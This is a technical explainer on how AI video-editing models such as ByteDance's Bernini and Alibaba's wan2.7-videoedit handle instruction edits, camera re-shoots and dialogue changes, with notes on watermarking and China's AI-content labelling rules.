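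Bernini's planner can't fully interpret complex instructions on its own, so Bernini still depends on a strong, separate language model to rewrite them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions, Bernini's overall score on ByteDance's own benchmark rose from 3.12 to 3.49 out of 5.

### How the model tells source from target

A transformer needs position information for each token, so video models attach a code for the token's time, height and width. When several videos and images are combined in one sequence, tokens from different ones can have the same code. For example, the top left corner of the source video's first frame has the same code as the top left corner of the output's first frame and of every reference image, so the model cannot tell them apart from the code alone.

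Rotary position embedding, the usual way to encode a token's position, treats the token's numbers as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on that position. Attention then depends on the difference between two tokens' angles. Bernini adds another rotation that depends on whether the token belongs to the output, numbered 0, or to one of the inputs, numbered 1, 2 and so on.

Suppose that, for one pair of numbers, a position gives an angle of 40 degrees and each step in the numbering adds 15. A token in the output gets 40 degrees, and the token at the same place in the source video gets 55. At another position the angles might be 70 and 85, but the difference is still 15. The model can learn that this difference means "the same place in the source video" anywhere in the frame. The real code uses many pairs that rotate at different rates, which makes a change of source much harder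 to confuse with a change of position.

ByteDance compared this with the ordinary code and with a version that adds a learned label to each token to show its origin. With both alternatives, parts of the reference images leaked into the wrong places. A picture meant to supply only a style also affected the background, and a duck's head came out wrong. These were again selected examples, but this kind of leakage is still worth looking for in any edit with a reference image, including one made with wan2.7-videoedit. If the sweater in the picture lies on a red sofa, red may appear elsewhere in the clip.

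### Balancing the instruction against the source

Even with all this information, a diffusion model may follow some of its inputs too weakly. Developers correct this with guidance. At each step, Bernini's renderer makes several predictions, beginning with no inputs at all and adding one kind at a time. The difference between two successive predictions is the effect of the input it just received. The system then multiplies each effect by a weight and adds them up. For editing a video by instruction, the weights are:

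prediction = base + 1.25 × source video + 1.25 × reference image + 4.0 × text + 0.5 × plan

"Base" is the prediction without inputs, and each of the other terms is the effect of one input. If all the weights were 1, the sum would equal the ordinary prediction with every input. A weight above 1 exaggerates an input's effect, and a weight below 1 reduces it. If the user supplies no reference image, the image's term should be zero, since the two predictions it compares are the same.

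Once the renderer has the source video, the instruction may change its prediction only slightly, and the high weight for text compensates for that. The high weight therefore does not mean that text mostly determines the result.

A small invented example shows the trade-off. A user wants to turn a white sweater black and leave the grey wall behind it alone. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 10 (white), the sweater is at 8 and the wall at 6. Suppose the renderer's predictions give these effects:

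| | Base | Source video | Text | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 5.0 | +2.4 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Wall | 5.0 | +0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |

The word "black" mainly darkens the sweater, but it also darkens the wall a little. With Bernini's weights, the sweater comes out at 5 + 1.25 × 2.4 − 4 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. Changing one weight at a time gives:

| Weights | Sweater (should be 0) | Wall (should be 6) |
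|---|---|---|
| Bernini's | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Text raised from 4.0 to 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Source video raised from 1.25 to 1.75 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

A higher text weight makes the sweater properly black but darkens the wall further. A higher source weight restores the wall but leaves the sweater dark grey. Either weight can be set too high. With a source weight of 3.0, for example, the wall's brightness would be 7.0, higher than in the original. Exaggeration like this makes colours look oversaturated in real videos, and Bernini uses an additional correction to reduce it.

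No single set of weights is best for every edit. When the user supplies a reference image, ByteDance changes the weights to 3.0 for the image, 1.5 for the plan and only 0.75 for the source video, while the text weight stays at 4.0. Presumably the new object has to replace part of the original picture, which is harder when the source video has a high weight. wan2.7-videoedit has no setting for these weights. If it uses this kind of guidance, Alibaba has chosen the balance, and users can influence it only through their written instructions.

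Guidance is also slow. Making five predictions at each of 40 steps would mean running the renderer 200 times for one clip. ByteDance trained a faster copy to produce the guided result directly and in fewer steps. It needs four runs, and the developers judged its quality comparable to that of a version that needs 80.

### Where the training examples come from

To learn editing from examples, a model needs a source video, an edited video and an instruction describing the change. *InsViE-1M* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that good examples are hard to collect, and that most existing collections contain short, low-resolution clips with poor edits. Almost nobody films a scene twice with identical movements and only one change, such as a different sweater. Developers therefore have to manufacture the examples, and each method introduces its own faults, which the model can learn.

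**Hiding parts of real videos.** VACE largely avoids the problem. Its developers take an ordinary clip, cover an area or extract a pose track, and train the model to recreate the original, so the correct answer is always real footage. But the training data contains only descriptions of finished videos, not commands such as "change the cat to a dog", which is probably why users of wan2.1-vace-plus have to write descriptions too. A mask that follows an object closely also reveals its shape. When ByteDance used VACE to replace objects, the new objects tended to keep the outlines of the old ones. An editor trained on enough of these clips could learn to do the same, for example by making a sports car as tall as the van it replaces.

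**Synthetic edits.** ByteDance began with such replacements and with clips from DiffuEraser, a tool for removing objects. The removals left visible traces, which a model trained on the clips can learn to reproduce. The developers used this flawed material to train an intermediate model, which takes a source video and an edited version of its first frame and applies the change to the rest of the clip. They could then edit the first frame with a good image editor, since image editing is more mature than video editing. The examples made this way were cleaner and covered more kinds of edit, including changes of style.

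They also swapped the two clips in many examples and wrote a new instruction. If the synthetic edit removes a dog from a real video, the swapped example asks the model to add a dog. The real footage is the correct answer, and the input contains the smudge left by removing the dog. This should teach the model to produce real textures. But it may also teach the model to use smudges as a hint for where to add the dog, and a user's video will not have any.

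If the developers make a reference image by cutting the sweater out of the target video, the model can learn to paste the picture in without adapting it. To prevent this, ByteDance first has an image editor move each object into a different scene. For people, it instead looks for another clip of the same person in the same video or series, because image editors often change faces.

**Pairs from the same raw video.** ByteDance also collected 20 million pairs of unedited clips, with each pair taken from a single longer video. Software scores the similarity of the two clips, where 1 means identical, and keeps pairs between 0.65 and 0.95. Both clips must last between 2 and 10 seconds, half of the pairs must centre on people, and no video may supply more than 100 pairs. A large Qwen model then compares the clips and writes an instruction that would turn one into the other. In one example, a bag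 is closed in the first clip and open in the second. In another, the camera has moved closer to a high-rise building.

These pairs have no synthetic artifacts, and they contain changes that are difficult to fake, such as new gestures and viewpoints. But too much changes at once. Between two moments of a cooking video, the cook's hands move, the steam drifts and the light shifts, and no instruction lists every change. The model therefore learns that details the instruction doesn't mention may change, when it should preserve them. *Bernini* reports that the pairs made the model more versatile, but could also make it follow instructions less closely and cause inconsistencies in areas that should have stayed the same.

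ByteDance used the pairs early in the renderer's training and then phased them out. At first they made up 11% of the examples, and a similar collection of still images made up another 11%. Their share fell steadily to zero as cleaner edits replaced them. Even then, video edits without a reference image were only 3.3% of the mix, compared with 40% for edits of still images, so Bernini apparently learned much of its video editing from still images.

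ByteDance's claim that Bernini can also change movement without explicit training examples seems too strong, because one of its own sample pairs has an instruction to change a woman's hand gestures into a pose with her hands clasped under her chin.

Alibaba's phrase "aligned video edits" best fits synthetic examples, whose frames match point by point, unlike pairs taken from different moments of a video. But Alibaba also advertises changes to actions and camera work, which a model would have difficulty learning from perfectly matched frames alone. Either "aligned" means only that each source video has an edited version, or Alibaba used other kinds of training data that it left out of the announcement.

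## How does it change appearance, scene, action and camera work?

Alibaba Cloud's guide groups its sample edits by subject, such as elements, environment, style and camera work. An edit's difficulty depends more on whether the output stays aligned with the source video than on its subject. *OpenVE-3M* (He, Bu and colleagues, 2025) sorts three million training pairs into aligned and non-aligned edits.

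The table applies the same test to Alibaba's samples, with one instruction (often shortened) for each type of edit.

| Edit | Sample instruction | What should still match the source |
|---|---|---|
| Add an object | "Add a black square piece of chocolate to the cup" | Everything else |
| Remove an object | "Remove the train from the video" | Everything else |
| Replace an object | "Change the cat to a dog" | Everything outside the animal |
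| Clothing from a picture | "wear the striped sweater from the image" | The body, its movements and the scene |
| Season | "Change the background season to a snowy winter" | Layout and movement |
| Weather | "from the current cloudy day to a sunny day" | Layout and movement |
| Light | "from white to a warm tone" | Layout and movement |
| Background | "change the video background to a gym" | The woman in front |
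| Style | "Convert the entire frame to a watercolor painting style" | Layout and movement |
| Action | "take a spoonful of soup and drink it" | The room, if the camera stays still |
| Emotion | "becomes sad and she starts to cry" | Most of the frame outside her face |
| Camera movement | "a clockwise orbit around the character" | Only what happens, and when |
| Copied action | "imitate the actions of the person in the video" | Only the movements |
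| Copied camera path | "Reference the camera movement of the original video" | Only the camera's path |
| Copied effects | "Reference the special effects of the video" | Only the effects |

Edits ranging from adding an object to changing the style are aligned. Edits that introduce new actions, emotions or camera movements are non-aligned. Copying edits use the source video as a pattern for a new scene.

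### What has to follow an aligned edit

An aligned edit usually affects more than the object in the instruction. A square of chocolate in a cup needs a shadow, and the rim has to hide part of the chocolate. A hand passing in front of the cup has to cover it too. The sweater's stripes have to bend with the folds and disappear behind a crossed arm. When these details are wrong, the new object looks pasted on, a "sticker-like" fault that *CoVEBench* often found in edits by closed models.

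Removing an object, such as a train, leaves a hole to fill. If the train passes through the shot, other frames show what was behind it, and the model can use them. If the train is parked there for the whole clip, the model has to make up the wall or landscape behind it.

Changing the light affects every pixel. The prompt in Alibaba's lighting sample is for a warm tone that keeps the details of the character's skin tone. A camera records roughly the colour of a surface multiplied by the colour of the light. If a patch of skin reflects 80% of red light, 60% of green and 50% of blue, and the new light has the same amount of red as the old one but 85% as much green and 65% as much blue, the skin's values change from (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) to (0.80, 0.51, 0.33). The character would look out of place if the skin stayed the same, but a flat orange tint would wash out the differences between cheeks,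 lips and forehead.

The change from a cloudy to a sunny day is harder because the direction of the light changes too. Under cloud, light comes from the whole sky and shadows are faint. The sun casts hard shadows on one side, so the model has to work out the shape of the face and the ground, then move the new shadows with the character. The woman in the gym can keep her outline and movements, but she also needs new lighting, because daylight on her face would not match a room lit from the ceiling. If the source camera moves, the gym also has to shift behind her at the right rate.

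The main risk in changing a video's style is flicker, which happens if, for instance, the brush strokes of a watercolour land in different places in each frame. To limit flicker in *Goku*, a large dataset for video editing, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restyle the first frame and spread the style through the clip, much as ByteDance did for Bernini. They use a depth map of every frame to hold the shapes in place.

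He et al. made most of their aligned pairs in a similar way, but replaced depth maps with outlines traced from the original clip because outlines kept more detail. The outlines make the edited clip follow the source's layout and timing but, like VACE's masks, they probably also make a new object keep the old one's shape.

### Why add "Keep everything else the same"?

Editing models often change things the instruction didn't mention. In one comparison by He and colleagues, the instruction was to change the clothes of one woman in a group of three. The open model Lucy-Edit changed everyone's clothes. Another, ICVE, changed the other two people's clothes and identities, and a third, Ditto, edited the wrong person and altered the background.

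A request to keep everything else unchanged explicitly tells the video model, and the language model that rewrites the instruction beforehand, to leave the other two people alone. Alibaba has not published a comparison of results with and without this request, so how much it helps is unknown.

The editing instruction also can't always be taken literally. In Alibaba's winter sample, the instruction is to put snow on the trees and keep the river the same. If the river reflects the trees, an unchanged river would show green trees under white ones. In the weather sample, the instruction is to make it sunny and leave everything else unchanged, but sunshine also changes the shadows.

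It is probably better to name the most important things to keep. Alibaba does this in several samples, which include instructions to keep the river, the woman's actions or the character's skin tone. Neither of its two samples for changing camera work includes an instruction to keep everything else, which makes sense because a new viewpoint moves everything in the frame.

### Changing what a person does

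Alibaba's sample for a new action makes a man drink a spoonful of soup. Suppose the source video shows him sitting still, with his hand beside the bowl. The model has to do several things that an aligned edit does not require:

1. **Plan the movement.** The hand has to reach the spoon, dip it, lift it to the mouth and put it down, without the spoon passing through the bowl or his fingers.
2. **Generate unseen surfaces.** The source may never show the inside of his mouth, the underside of the spoon or the patch of table that his arm was covering.
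3. **Keep his identity in new poses.** He has to look like the same man with his head tilted and his mouth open, even if the source only shows his face at rest.
4. **Fit the action into the clip.** The editor cannot make the clip longer, so a five-second source leaves five seconds for the whole sequence. Steam, other diners and the camera should meanwhile continue at their original pace.

Crying needs less movement, but viewers notice small errors in a face. In the sample request, the girl "becomes sad" and starts to cry, so her expression has to change during the clip rather than be tearful from the first frame. Changing a character's lines also requires matching the lips to the new speech.

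Training examples are hard to make for any edit, and they are especially scarce for edits that change a subject's movement. Xie, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving and Expanding Video Editing Capabilities Without Videos* that the second clip in a pair has to change how the subject moves while matching the scene, camera and timing of the first.

### What does a clockwise orbit require?

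Alibaba's first camera sample asks for "a clockwise orbit around the character, with the character following the camera's movement". Suppose the source is a five-second shot of a woman facing a fixed camera. Seen from above, a clockwise orbit takes the camera to its own left, towards her right side. The source video cannot supply:

- **Most of the background.** If the lens takes in 60 degrees, the source shows a sixth of the distant surroundings. A full circle shows all of them, including whatever was behind the original camera.
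- **The far side of things.** The camera will see the back of her chair and objects that she was hiding.
- **Exact distances.** Near objects have to slide across the frame faster than far ones. The model has to estimate how far away each one is from a flat picture.
- **The position of the lights.** A lamp beside the original camera lights her face. From behind her, the same lamp would shine into the lens and leave her in silhouette.
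- **Her movements from the new angles.** Each moment of her performance exists from one viewpoint only. Three seconds in, the model has to show what her hands were doing three seconds in, but from behind or from the side.

The instruction also doesn't specify how far around the camera should move, how fast, or at what height. A full circle in five seconds is 72 degrees per second, which is fast enough to make a quiet scene feel frantic.

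If the last part of the request means that the woman turns her whole body to follow the camera, her face stays in view and the model doesn't have to generate the back of her head. But it does have to show her feet shuffling, her coat swinging and the light moving across her face, so the edit changes her action as well as the camera work. If only her eyes or head follow the camera, the back of her body comes into view.

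### Re-shooting a clip along a new camera path

Researchers have developed several methods for this task and described some of them in much more detail than Alibaba has described its own. Bai, Xia and colleagues (2025), from Zhejiang University and Kuaishou, developed *ReCamMaster*, a widely used method. Filming real scenes with many moving cameras at once is expensive, so they built theirs in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. They animated 13,600 scenes and filmed each with ten synchronised virtual cameras, which gave them 136,000 clips.

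Each training example uses clips from two of the ten cameras, one as the source and the other as the correct answer. The model also receives 12 numbers per frame that give the second camera's position and direction. It does not receive the first camera's path, because software often estimates camera paths badly from real footage. Bai and colleagues added noise to the source clips to stop the model from learning the look of a video game. In 40% of the examples, they also withheld either the whole source or everything after its first frame, which made the model better at generating things the source doesn't show.

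*ReCamMaster* compared ways of supplying the source video. Stacking each source frame on the matching output frame gave 521,000 confidently matching pixels between source and result. Putting source and output in one long sequence, as UNIC does, gave 906,000, a clear advantage for an edit whose frames don't line up with the source. ReCamMaster still draws hands poorly, and *PartiCam* (2026) reports visible artifacts when ReCamMaster has to follow difficult camera paths.

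Re-shooting has since become faster. *FlashRender* (Park, Kim and Chung, 2026) re-shoots a clip within seconds on one high-end processor, using a 25th of the usual sampling computation.

Another approach estimates the scene's shape first. *One Shot, Any View*, a system from Tencent, estimates the distance of every pixel in the source video and turns the pixels into coloured points in space. It then renders those points along the new camera path, producing a rough video with holes where the source showed nothing and, often, stretched faces. A video model takes the position of things from this rough video and their appearance from the source.

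In *One Shot, Any View*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on 90,000 rendered pairs. The rough videos in these pairs are clean, so a model trained only on them copied the distortions in real footage, such as fused arms. They therefore added about 10,000 clips of real scenes that two cameras filmed at the same time.

The position codes, which the model uses to determine which tokens belong together, also had to be chosen carefully. When the output had exactly the same codes as the rough video and the source, a footballer appeared as two transparent copies. When the codes were far apart, there was one footballer, but the ball left his foot at the wrong moment. Shifting the output's codes by less than half a frame solved both problems.

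Huang and colleagues tested the system on 50 scenes for which they had real footage from the requested viewpoint. They split the scenes by whether the rough video covered more or less than half of the new frame. Position errors are fractions of the distance between the old and new cameras:

| System | Direction error, small change | Direction error, large change | Position error, small change | Position error, large change |
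|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista4D | 1.1° | 4.8° | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| CameraAnything | 2.2° | 3.9° | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One Shot, Any View | 1.6° | 2.2° | 0.33 | 0.80 |

For large changes, even the best system pointed the camera in about the right direction but misplaced it by 80% of the distance it was supposed to move. Some of that may be measurement error, since software estimated the positions from the videos. Still, an orbit around a character soon becomes a large change, so it will probably look plausible but not follow the requested path accurately.

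Most of the remaining faults are details that the system makes up. If the source shows a performer only from behind, the system has to make up the expression, and two new views of the same moment can show different expressions. Extra people sometimes appear. When software enlarges the picture, small faces can change into those of other people.

Reference images help with some of this. Huang and colleagues tested a source video that showed a runner from behind. The system reproduced the small logo on the front of his shirt when they supplied a portrait of him, but left the shirt plain when they didn't. Users of wan2.7-videoedit could try this too, but Alibaba has not shown whether reference images improve camera edits.

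ReCamMaster and One Shot, Any View receive the camera path as exact geometry. Huang and colleagues keep camera directions out of the text because words are ambiguous about direction, size and timing. Users of wan2.7-videoedit can only use words to describe how the camera should re-shoot an existing scene. Alibaba's second camera sample, for example, includes the instruction "a tilt-up while simultaneously looking down", but in English film terms a tilt-up points the lens upwards. It probably means the camera should rise while pointing down. Users would do better to describe the start and end of the shot, for example "start at eye level and rise above her until the camera looks down on her head".

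### Are all camera edits this hard?

Changing the framing can be much easier than orbiting the camera around the subject. Going from a wide shot to a close-up needs finer detail, but the source already shows the subject from the correct angle. The reverse needs new scenery around the edges.

He et al. tested switches between close-up, medium and wide shots, scoring the results from 1 to 5. Ten open models scored between 1.00 and 1.51, so they hardly ever succeeded. Runway's closed model Aleph scored 4.48, its best result for any type of edit, though on only 30 clips. Closed models can therefore be good at reframing, but this is little evidence of how well they handle camera orbits. *CoVEBench* found that camera and motion edits in general were harder than background or style edits, even for closed models, including Wan2.7.

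The training data probably explains part of the gap between open and closed models. He and colleagues made their own shot-size pairs by having ByteDance's video generator Seedance produce a sequence of three shots of the same subject, then cutting up the sequence. Their model scored only 1.24 even after training on these pairs. They suspect that its design partly caused the low score, because it stacks the source on the output, an arrangement that did badly in ReCamMaster's tests.

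### Goku and I2VT-17K

Two datasets from 2026 are designed to train video-editing models to change movement. Both came out after wan2.7-videoedit, so they show what such training can achieve but not how Alibaba trained its model.

Goku contains two million pairs of clips at 720p, covering ten kinds of edit. For new camera movements, Liang and colleagues ran existing clips through ReCamMaster, covering more than 20 patterns. They built complex patterns from simple moves, such as a pan followed by a push towards the subject. For new actions, they used Wan2.2 to generate two clips of the same subject from different descriptions, such as walking and running. To put a subject somewhere else, they moved it in the first frame with an image editor and used Wan2.2 to generate the rest of the clip. They then used software to reject about 88% of what they had made.

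They trained an editor, Goku-Edit, on the result and tested it on 1,000 cases of their own. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Camera movement | Subject movement | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucyEdit (open) | 0.637 | 0.598 | 0.549 |
| Goku-Edit | 0.927 | 0.633 | 0.627 |
| Runway (closed) | 0.891 | 0.614 | 0.758 |
| Luma (closed) | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.741 |

The gain in camera movement is large, but the score measures only whether the picture moves as requested, such as panning to the right. A model could score well and still invent an implausible room. The gain in subject movement is small. The people who made Goku-Edit's training data also designed the test, which gave Goku-Edit an advantage.

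Xie and colleagues found serious faults in some of Goku's subject-movement pairs. In one, the instruction was to lower a waving hand. The hand went down, but then the person froze, although their lips were moving in the source. In another, the instruction was to turn a dancer's torso by 20 degrees, but the edited clip showed a different dance. An editor trained on such pairs may learn to replace the whole performance when asked for a small change of pose.

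Their own dataset, I2VT-17K, avoids the problem by using 17,227 still images with instructions instead of videos. About 8,600 of the instructions ask for new actions, facial expressions or body movements, 2,590 ask for new lighting, and the rest ask for ordinary edits. None ask for camera edits.

The method treats a picture as a single-frame video. A video editor edits the picture by removing noise in ten steps. At each step, a good image editor receives the same partly denoised latent and predicts how to continue, and training moves the video editor's prediction towards the image editor's. This works directly because both models use Wan2.1's compression network. After 200 rounds of training, the video editor works alone on whole clips and relies on what it had already learned about movement.

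Xie and colleagues tried this on three editors. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the edits from 1 to 5, before and after training:

| Editor | Action | Expression | Body movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernini-R, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.83 → 3.21 | 2.00 → 3.58 | 1.14 → 2.18 |
| Bernini-R, 14 billion parameters | 2.48 → 3.38 | 2.21 → 3.51 | 2.06 → 2.91 |
| VideoCoF, 14 billion parameters | 1.21 → 3.36 | 1.26 → 4.04 | 1.04 → 2.60 |

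These are big improvements for such a small dataset, and measures of flicker and smoothness hardly changed. In a separate comparison, 20 volunteers preferred the edits that the smaller version of Bernini-R made after training in 68% of cases, and the ones it made before training in 7%. With the larger version, half of the body-movement comparisons were ties.

Whole-body movements such as standing up remained the hardest for every editor. A still image can show a woman standing, but not how she gets out of the chair. The method therefore seems better suited to changing a pose or expression than to creating a sequence like drinking soup, where the order and timing of the movements matter.

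Xie and colleagues also found that "turn to the left" confused the image editor, because it could mean the person's left or the viewer's. They wrote "the arm on the left side of the frame" instead, and the same wording should be safer with wan2.7-videoedit.

### Copying movement, camera paths and effects

To make a person in a picture imitate a performer in a video, wan2.7-videoedit has to fit the performer's movements to a different body. If the person has shorter arms, copying the performer's joint angles exactly could leave a hand short of the face it was meant to touch. If the performer turns around, the model also has to generate the person's back, which the picture does not show.

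In the sample that turns five people into street musicians, the model has to adapt the copied movements to fit a guitar or a drum, unless the people were already moving like musicians.

In its example of copying a camera path, Alibaba supplies a source video with fast camera movement and a picture of a woman, and asks for a video of her walking the red carpet at an awards ceremony with the same camera movement. The source video shows the path exactly, which avoids the ambiguity of describing it in words. Each request takes only one source video, so a user can copy a camera move into a newly generated scene but has no documented way to apply it to a scene they have already filmed.

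Another sample transfers effects in the same way, taking them from a video and applying them to a woman in a picture, at a party. The instruction does not name the effect, so the model has to separate it from the rest of the source, including the original person and background. A user could reduce the risk of copying too much by naming the effect, as in "copy only the sparks around her hands".

### Alibaba's claims about camera work and lighting

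In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud promised "dozens of basic and complex camera movements" with "perfect lighting consistency". It also advertised thousands of style combinations and more than 50 emotional expressions. Some of these claims may apply only to the models that generate new clips.

The published evidence consists of demonstrations. In the editing guide, two samples change the camera movement of an existing clip and one copies a camera path. The guide also shows five visual styles and one emotion. Alibaba does not list the supported camera movements or say how many attempts each sample took.

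Dozens of movements is believable, since Goku covers more than 20 patterns by combining a few simple ones. But accepting an instruction for a movement is easier than carrying it out, and the number of movements doesn't measure quality.

The claim of "perfect" lighting is much harder to believe. When the camera orbits, the model has to infer lamps and windows outside the original frame and keep every highlight and shadow consistent with them. Alibaba has published no measurement of this, and a good-looking clip is weak evidence because viewers have no footage from the new angle to compare it with. A fairer test would film a scene with two cameras, give the model one recording, and compare its version of the second view with the real one, as Huang and colleagues did for camera position.

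## How does it change what a person says, and what rules apply?

One sample edit in Alibaba Cloud's guide changes what two girls say in a video. The instruction is to keep "the character's voice and tone" but have the girl on the left say "Mom, what color is this?" and the girl on the right say "It's green, baby". The request includes no recording, mask or timings, so the model has to determine who speaks when, generate new speech in both voices, and match the girls' mouth movements to it.

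Alibaba Cloud claimed in its launch announcement that Wan2.7-Video edits dialogue by "auto-syncing lip movements and preserving unique vocal signatures", but gave no measurements of either. The editor's manual does not cover which languages people in the clip can speak, how many speakers the editor can handle, or whether it works on faces seen from the side.

### From a written line to a moving mouth

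Suppose an advertiser has filmed an actor playing a home cook, who tastes a soup and says "It's ready in ten minutes". After the shoot, the company changes the recipe and wants him to say "five" instead of "ten". The usual name for fitting a speaker's mouth to new speech is visual dubbing. A typical system would go through these steps:

1. **Find the speaker.** The system matches the voice to a moving mouth. With two people in the shot, it also has to divide the soundtrack between them.
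2. **Capture the voice.** A network turns a sample of the actor's speech into an embedding that represents the sound of his voice whatever the words are.
3. **Synthesise the line.** A speech model receives the new words and the embedding. To keep his tone as well, it needs the rhythm, pitch and loudness of the original delivery.
4. **Hide the old mouth.** The system masks the lower face in every frame, because a model that receives the old lip movements tends to copy them.
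5. **Generate the new mouth.** A video model fills in the lips, teeth, jaw and cheeks in time with the new speech. It takes the actor's looks and the lighting from the rest of his face and from other frames.
6. **Mix the sound.** The new voice needs the echo of the kitchen and the right volume beside the other sounds.

Developers can train the video model by covering the mouth in ordinary footage and supplying the soundtrack, so that the model learns to restore the original picture. VACE also learned from ordinary footage with parts hidden.

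The method keeps the rest of the original performance, which may not fit the new line. If the actor raised his eyebrows on "ten", he will raise them on "five", which works. But if the new line is "It's ready when you are", the eyebrows may go up on the wrong word. The clip's length is also fixed, so a much longer line would have to be rushed.

Even the one-word change is visible on the speaker's lips. They stay apart throughout "ten", but "five" begins and ends with the lower lip against the upper teeth. The next word, "minutes", starts with closed lips. These movements are very fast for a video model. The open Wan2.1 packs four frames into each time step of its latent, so at 16 frames per second one step covers a quarter of a second. The lips can close and open again in that time, so the latent has to store the whole movement in a single step. Alibaba has not said how Wan2.7 handles this.

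A newer approach generates sound and picture together, rather than fitting a mouth to finished speech. One model removes noise from both at once, so each can influence the other. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 works this way, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Seedance 2.0 can also change the audio in an existing video.

wan2.7-videoedit seems more likely to use joint generation than a chain of separate tools. Wan models have produced sound since Wan2.5, and Alibaba calls the new suite's architecture "end-to-end", though neither fact is conclusive.

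### Measuring lips and voices

Researchers often measure lip synchronisation with SyncNet, a network that compares short pieces of mouth video and sound. It turns each piece into a list of numbers, and the two lists are close together when the mouth fits the sound. The tester shifts the soundtrack earlier and later and notes the distance at each shift. Two scores come out of this:

- **Distance:** the smallest value found at any shift. Lower is better.
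- **Confidence:** the median distance minus the smallest. Higher is better.

As an invented example, the edited cook might have a distance of 7 at the best shift and 14 at the median. The confidence is the difference, 7, which means one alignment fits far better than the others. If his lips still matched the old line, the distances might be 12 and 13, for a confidence of only 1. The size of the best shift also matters, since a soundtrack that fits well only when moved by three frames is a tenth of a second out of sync at 30 frames per second.

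Developers can train a system against SyncNet to score better than real footage without making the mouth look more natural. The scores are also less reliable when part of the mouth is hidden, as in a profile shot or behind a spoon, and these are the hardest cases to edit.

For the voice, testers compare the embeddings of the original and new speech, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

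A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If the original were (3, 4) and the copy (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. A different voice at (5, 0) would score 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and two genuine recordings of one person rarely score 1.

A high score does not mean that the tone has survived, because the cook's voice could be recognisable but flat. The instruction for the two girls covers both voice and tone, so a fair test would also need listeners to judge the delivery. It would have to check that each girl kept her own voice, since an editor could copy both voices well but swap them.

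### What happens to the original sound?

To change a spoken line, the advertiser has to leave the audio setting on "auto". The "origin" setting keeps the source video's sound, so viewers would still hear "ten minutes", though the speaker's lips might now match "five".

"Auto" has the opposite risk, that background music and the bubbling of the soup could change along with the voice. Alibaba does not explain whether the editor replaces only the voice or the whole soundtrack. Productions normally keep dialogue, music and effects on separate tracks, so it is safer to upload the shot with only the dialogue and add the music and effects afterwards.

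The advertiser could also avoid the synthetic voice by having the actor record the new line. An editor would put the recording on the source video's soundtrack, then set the audio to "origin" and instruct the model to match the actor's lips to the speech. Alibaba does not document this use, so it may not work, and the advertiser would have to pay for a recording session. But the actor would control how he sounds.

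### What stops someone from faking a statement?

The command that corrects a line about soup can also make a video falsely show a politician announcing a resignation or a colleague admitting to theft. Such an edit is harder to spot than a fully generated clip because the face, clothes and room are real.

Alibaba offers a visible mark, the text "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the bottom right corner. It is off by default, so someone who wants to deceive viewers doesn't have to disable it. The sample requests in Alibaba's guide and manual all turn it on, though, so developers who copy that code unchanged get the mark.

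Alibaba Cloud's manual for the editor doesn't describe any hidden mark, though the editor may still add one. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* explains how businesses can embed watermarks with a separate tool, and its *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes services for detecting and labelling AI content. A user can check a file's metadata for a label with ordinary software, but finding a watermark in the picture usually requires the maker's own detector.

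Alibaba Cloud's content screening may catch some obvious abuse, such as a fake speech by a head of state, though the manual does not list what the filters block. No filter can determine from a clip whether an unknown actor has agreed to a new line, and the request has no field for proof of consent.

ByteDance faced this problem with Seedance 2.0. Soon after the Chinese launch, a generated clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt led six top Hollywood studios to complain. The studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The dispute was unresolved in spring 2026. The studios' demands concerned their own copyright, which gives an actor little protection against a fake made from a holiday video.

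For users of its CapCut app, ByteDance added an invisible watermark and blocked input images containing real faces or copyrighted characters. It was unclear whether these safeguards also applied when people used the model through other companies' APIs. A ban on real faces would make sense for a video generator but would severely limit an editor, since most footage people want to correct shows real people. Checking that those people have consented would suit wan2.7-videoedit better.

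### China's labelling rules

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They require two kinds of label. Viewers can see or hear an explicit label, such as a notice at the start of a video. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic, who provided the service, and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

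Every generated file needs the metadata label, but the visible label is required only in certain situations. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* summarises these as content that could mislead or confuse the public. The full list is in an older regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), or Deep Synthesis Provisions. It includes imitated voices and manipulated faces, so the cook's new line would very probably need the visible label.

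These rules still apply when the model is sold through an API, because the accompanying national standard includes services offered "through programmable interfaces", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. But Article 9 of the measures lets a provider supply content without a visible label when the user requests it. The provider must make the user's labelling duties clear in its service agreement and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Alibaba may be relying on this exception to keep the visible mark off by default, although leaving a setting unchanged is a weak form of request.

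The exception covers only the visible label, so a file from the Chinese service should still carry the metadata. Alibaba goes further than the measures and tells businesses that all AI-generated content must have both visible and invisible identifiers.

The advertiser has duties too. Anyone who publishes synthetic content on an online platform in China must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform also checks the file, and its notice to viewers depends on what it finds:

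| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| A metadata label | The content is synthetic |
| No metadata label, but the user declares the content synthetic | It may be synthetic |
| Neither, but signs of AI generation | It is suspected of being synthetic |

Ordinary editing can move a clip to a lower row of this table. When the advertiser cuts the edited shot into a commercial and exports a new file, the software may drop the metadata. The measures prohibit "maliciously" deleting a label, which presumably doesn't cover accidental deletion, but the advertiser still has to declare the content.

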